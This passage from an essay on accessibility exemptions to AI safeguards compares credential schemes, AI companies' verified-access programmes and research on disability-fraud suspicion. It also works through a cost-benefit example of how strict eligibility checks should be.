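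4. Revocation. The library must be able to cancel the credential if she loses her phone or no longer qualifies. It can make every credential expire after a few weeks and renew it automatically. It can also publish a list of cancelled serial numbers, and with a zero-knowledge proof her phone can show that its number isn't on the list without revealing the number.

The phone's chip prevents copying, but she could still lend the phone to someone or charge bot owners to use it remotely. To limit this, the phone can compute a code from its secret key and the AI company's name. The code is always the same at that company and different everywhere else. The company can then allow one account per code and ten captchas a day without learning her name. The library has to cancel the old credential when she changes phones, or she would get another ten captchas a day with each new phone.

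None of this makes the library's original decision more accurate. If a doctor wrongly refuses to certify someone, that person doesn't get a credential, and a fraudster who fools the library gets a valid one. People without a recent smartphone also need another way to prove they are eligible.

Much of this technology is in use in 2026, but mostly to prove things other than disability. EU law requires each member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app for storing official credentials, by late December 2026. Users can choose which facts to show, and companies must register before asking for any. The law encourages zero-knowledge proofs but doesn't require them, and in 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the planned design would let companies link a user's visits. The law's list of facts that wallets must be able to confirm from public registers includes age and nationality but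 not disability.

Since late 2024, Italians have been able to keep their national disability card in a government app, mainly to show it in person. In 2025, Google began adding zero-knowledge proofs to its wallet so that people could prove their age. Some iPhone users already skip captchas because Apple vouches anonymously that their device is genuine. Apple's method may be the best solution for a blind user, since she can get past the captcha without disclosing anything about her sight.

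### What AI companies check now

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company's verification programmes for security specialists and life scientists now also control access to its Mythos 5.2 model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI has moved from restricting what its models can do towards checking who uses them. The table compares four arrangements, using Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's help page for its Daybreak security programme and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*.

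| Arrangement | Who can apply | What they must show | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, defensive security work | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity, a description of their work, and for organisations basic account security | Anthropic normally keeps their data to watch for misuse |
| Anthropic, simulated attacks | Organisations | All of that, stronger security, and evidence such as professional certificates or an accreditation | The same, with at most 75 users |
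| OpenAI Daybreak for individuals | Adults on eligible paid plans | Identity, and a physical security key for signing in | They lose access if they stop using the key |
| OpenAI biology research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation and a suitable research purpose | They must report misuse within 24 hours |

Anthropic asks for more proof as the work becomes more dangerous. Its top level, for testing systems such as power grids, involves a joint review with the US government. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states a similar principle, that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

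Some of Anthropic's procedures would suit an accessibility exemption. Anthropic aims to answer the simplest applications within two days. An organisation that applies for a higher level but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower one while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application. Unsuccessful applicants can try again after seven days.

Anthropic's identity check would be a poor way to verify eligibility for an accessibility exemption. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, the check asks for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Blurry photos are a common reason for failure, and Anthropic advises people to try again in better lighting. A blind person may have trouble telling whether a photo is blurred or the lighting is poor. Anthropic also rejects digital IDs, which would remove the need for a photograph and could reveal less personal information.

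An identity check also creates a sensitive record. Persona, which runs Anthropic's checks, holds the documents and selfies. It turns each selfie into a template of the person's face, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. The messaging service Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but dropped the plan after users objected.

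These programmes also refuse some people who deserve access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its ordinary safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed Daybreak check or explain why it failed. A security researcher with a determined employer may get access another way, but a disabled person applying alone has nobody to argue on their behalf.

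Services that copy voices for people losing their speech require much less paperwork. Apple's Personal Voice, released in 2023, doesn't require a diagnosis. But the user has to read aloud phrases that the phone selects, which excludes people who have already lost their speech.

Disabled people can currently best prove they are eligible through an organisation that already knows them. In 2024, OpenAI let a few partners test a voice-copying tool called Voice Engine. Doctors at one partner, a neuroscience institute in Rhode Island, used a short recording from a school video to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour. The doctors already knew who she was and what she had lost, so OpenAI didn't need to examine her medical records. ElevenLabs, a voice software company, offers free licences to people with permanent speech loss and works partly through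 patient charities.

### Suspicion and the burden of proof

Strict checks can do a lot of harm before anyone corrects them. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration ordered regular reviews of people receiving disability benefits, partly to find those who were pretending. Dorfman's *Fear of the Disability Con* recounts that nearly half of the initial reviews ended in a loss of benefits, and about 200,000 people lost their income within three years. Courts criticised the procedure, and Congress changed the law in 1984.

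Dorfman also surveyed 1,085 Americans. Of the 246 who were disabled, 58% had felt that others suspected them of faking. Some had given up their rights as a result. One woman with a heart condition and partial paralysis stopped renewing her parking permit because strangers verbally attacked her nearly every time she went out. Visible signs of disability didn't always prevent suspicion. When respondents saw a photograph of a woman standing up from a wheelchair to reach for vegetables, half had at least some doubt that she was disabled.

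Requiring paperwork doesn't seem to remove suspicion. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated misuse of disabled parking permits at 3.51 and passing pets off as service dogs at 3.05. American drivers generally need a professional's certificate to get a permit, while service dog owners need no papers. The two questions covered different behaviors, so the gap may have other causes, but it doesn't support the idea that certificates make the public trust disabled people.

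Dorfman (2022), in *[Un]Usual Suspects*, ran experiments with more than 3,200 Americans about disabled parking and queues at Disneyland to find out what causes suspicion. People were more suspicious when the disability wasn't visible, but it made no difference how scarce the spaces were or how long everyone else had to wait. A company therefore can't expect resentment to disappear just because its exemption takes nothing from other users.

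The two studies had opposite results for non-disabled people with a disabled friend or relative, who were more suspicious than others in the earlier survey but less suspicious in the experiments. Dorfman suggests that people answer general questions about abuse differently from questions about a particular case. If so, the staff who design an eligibility check may be more suspicious than they would be if they met the applicants.

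Reports from the public are a bad way to find impostors. An Illinois official told Dorfman that some people sat in car parks all day writing down the number plates of cars without a disabled permit on display. She estimated that about 70% of those drivers had a permit but had forgotten to hang it up. An AI company that suspended accounts because of such reports would mostly punish eligible users.

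### A worked example

How strict a check should be depends on how many people it wrongly refuses and how much damage impostors do. The numbers below are assumptions chosen to show the trade-off.

Suppose an AI company has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10,000 are eligible for an exemption and 8,000 of those apply. Another 4,950 people, or one in 200 of the ineligible users, claim falsely. The company could accept self-declaration. It could instead demand official documents, which would stop 95% of the false claims but also lose 30% of the true ones because people lack papers or give up. It could also accept proof of membership from a disability organisation. Suppose this lighter check stops 70% of false claims and loses 10% of true ones.

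| | Self-declaration | Membership check | Document check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible people who get in | 8,000 | 7,200 | 5,600 |
| Impostors who get in | 4,950 | 1,485 | About 250 |
| Eligible share of those who get in | 62% | 83% | 96% |
| Eligible applicants shut out | 0 | 800 | 2,400 |

The document check looks best if the company only considers the share of its approved users who are eligible. But compared with self-declaration, it shuts out 2,400 eligible people to stop about 4,700 impostors. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the check is worthwhile only if

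4,700 × harm of a false grant > 2,400 × good of a true grant.

So the check is worthwhile only if a false grant does more than about half as much harm as a true grant does good. A false grant does almost no harm when the exemption lets people hear who is smiling in a photograph, so the check would be a mistake in that case.

Whether the document check is worthwhile depends heavily on how many people claim falsely. If only 495 did, the check would stop about 470 of them and still shut out 2,400 eligible people. To justify that, a grant to a false claimant would have to do more than five times as much harm as a grant to an eligible person does good. Companies should try to find out how many people lie before they build a strict check.

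Compared with self-declaration, the membership check shuts out 800 eligible people and stops 3,465 impostors, so it is worthwhile once the harm of a false grant exceeds 0.23 times the good of a true one. Moving from the membership check to documents shuts out another 1,600 eligible people and stops only about 1,240 more impostors, so it is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds 1.3 times the good. With these numbers, the company should require stricter proof as the ratio of harm to good rises, taking people's word below 0.23, asking for membership between 0.23 and 1.3, and demanding documents above 1.3.

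The calculation treats every lost applicant as an average one, which probably understates the harm done by strict checks. The people who can't produce documents may include the poorest or most isolated, who may need the exemption most. The calculation also assumes that each impostor gets only one exemption. If accounts are free and the company accepts self-declaration, the owner of a bot network can open a thousand accounts and claim to be blind on all of them. A captcha exemption therefore needs a way to limit each person to one account, even if the company asks for little evidence of disability.

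### Checks after access

A company can also ask for less proof at the start if it limits the harm each impostor can do. In the example, self-declaration admits 4,950 impostors. If each has one account and a limit of ten captchas a day, together they can solve at most 49,500 a day. That is still a lot, but one criminal with unlimited access could solve far more. The limit also doesn't exclude any eligible person.

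*Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to AI in biology, argues that verifying users at the start and monitoring them afterwards depend on each other. It takes its model from banks, which verify their customers and then watch for suspicious transactions. Verification at the start can't detect someone who begins to misuse the tool later. Monitoring can detect misuse, but a company that doesn't know who its users are can't say who was responsible.

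A company may not need a user's name to grant an accessibility exemption. A digital credential produces a code for each company, which is enough to link misuse to one account and close it. If the harm is serious enough for the police to need a name, as with voice fraud, the company can ask for identification at the start or arrange for the library to reveal the name under a court order. The second option protects honest users better, but it doesn't work with a credential that even the library can't trace.

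Logs can be more intrusive than the original proof of eligibility. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and answers for 30 days by default to look for misuse. A security company's log would mostly contain code, but a blind man's might contain his bank statements, his prescriptions and photographs of his children, and the log would be kept because he is blind. For captchas, a company can avoid most of this by recording only how many the AI solved for the user and when. For a copied voice, it could store the hidden mark that identifies the account, without the words the person spoke.

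Withdrawing access can also go wrong. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak's lower level after finding a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. They could still use the ordinary models. A woman who speaks to her family through a copy of her own voice would lose her voice a second time if her access were withdrawn. Unless her provider has evidence of fraud, it should let her keep using the voice while it checks her eligibility again.
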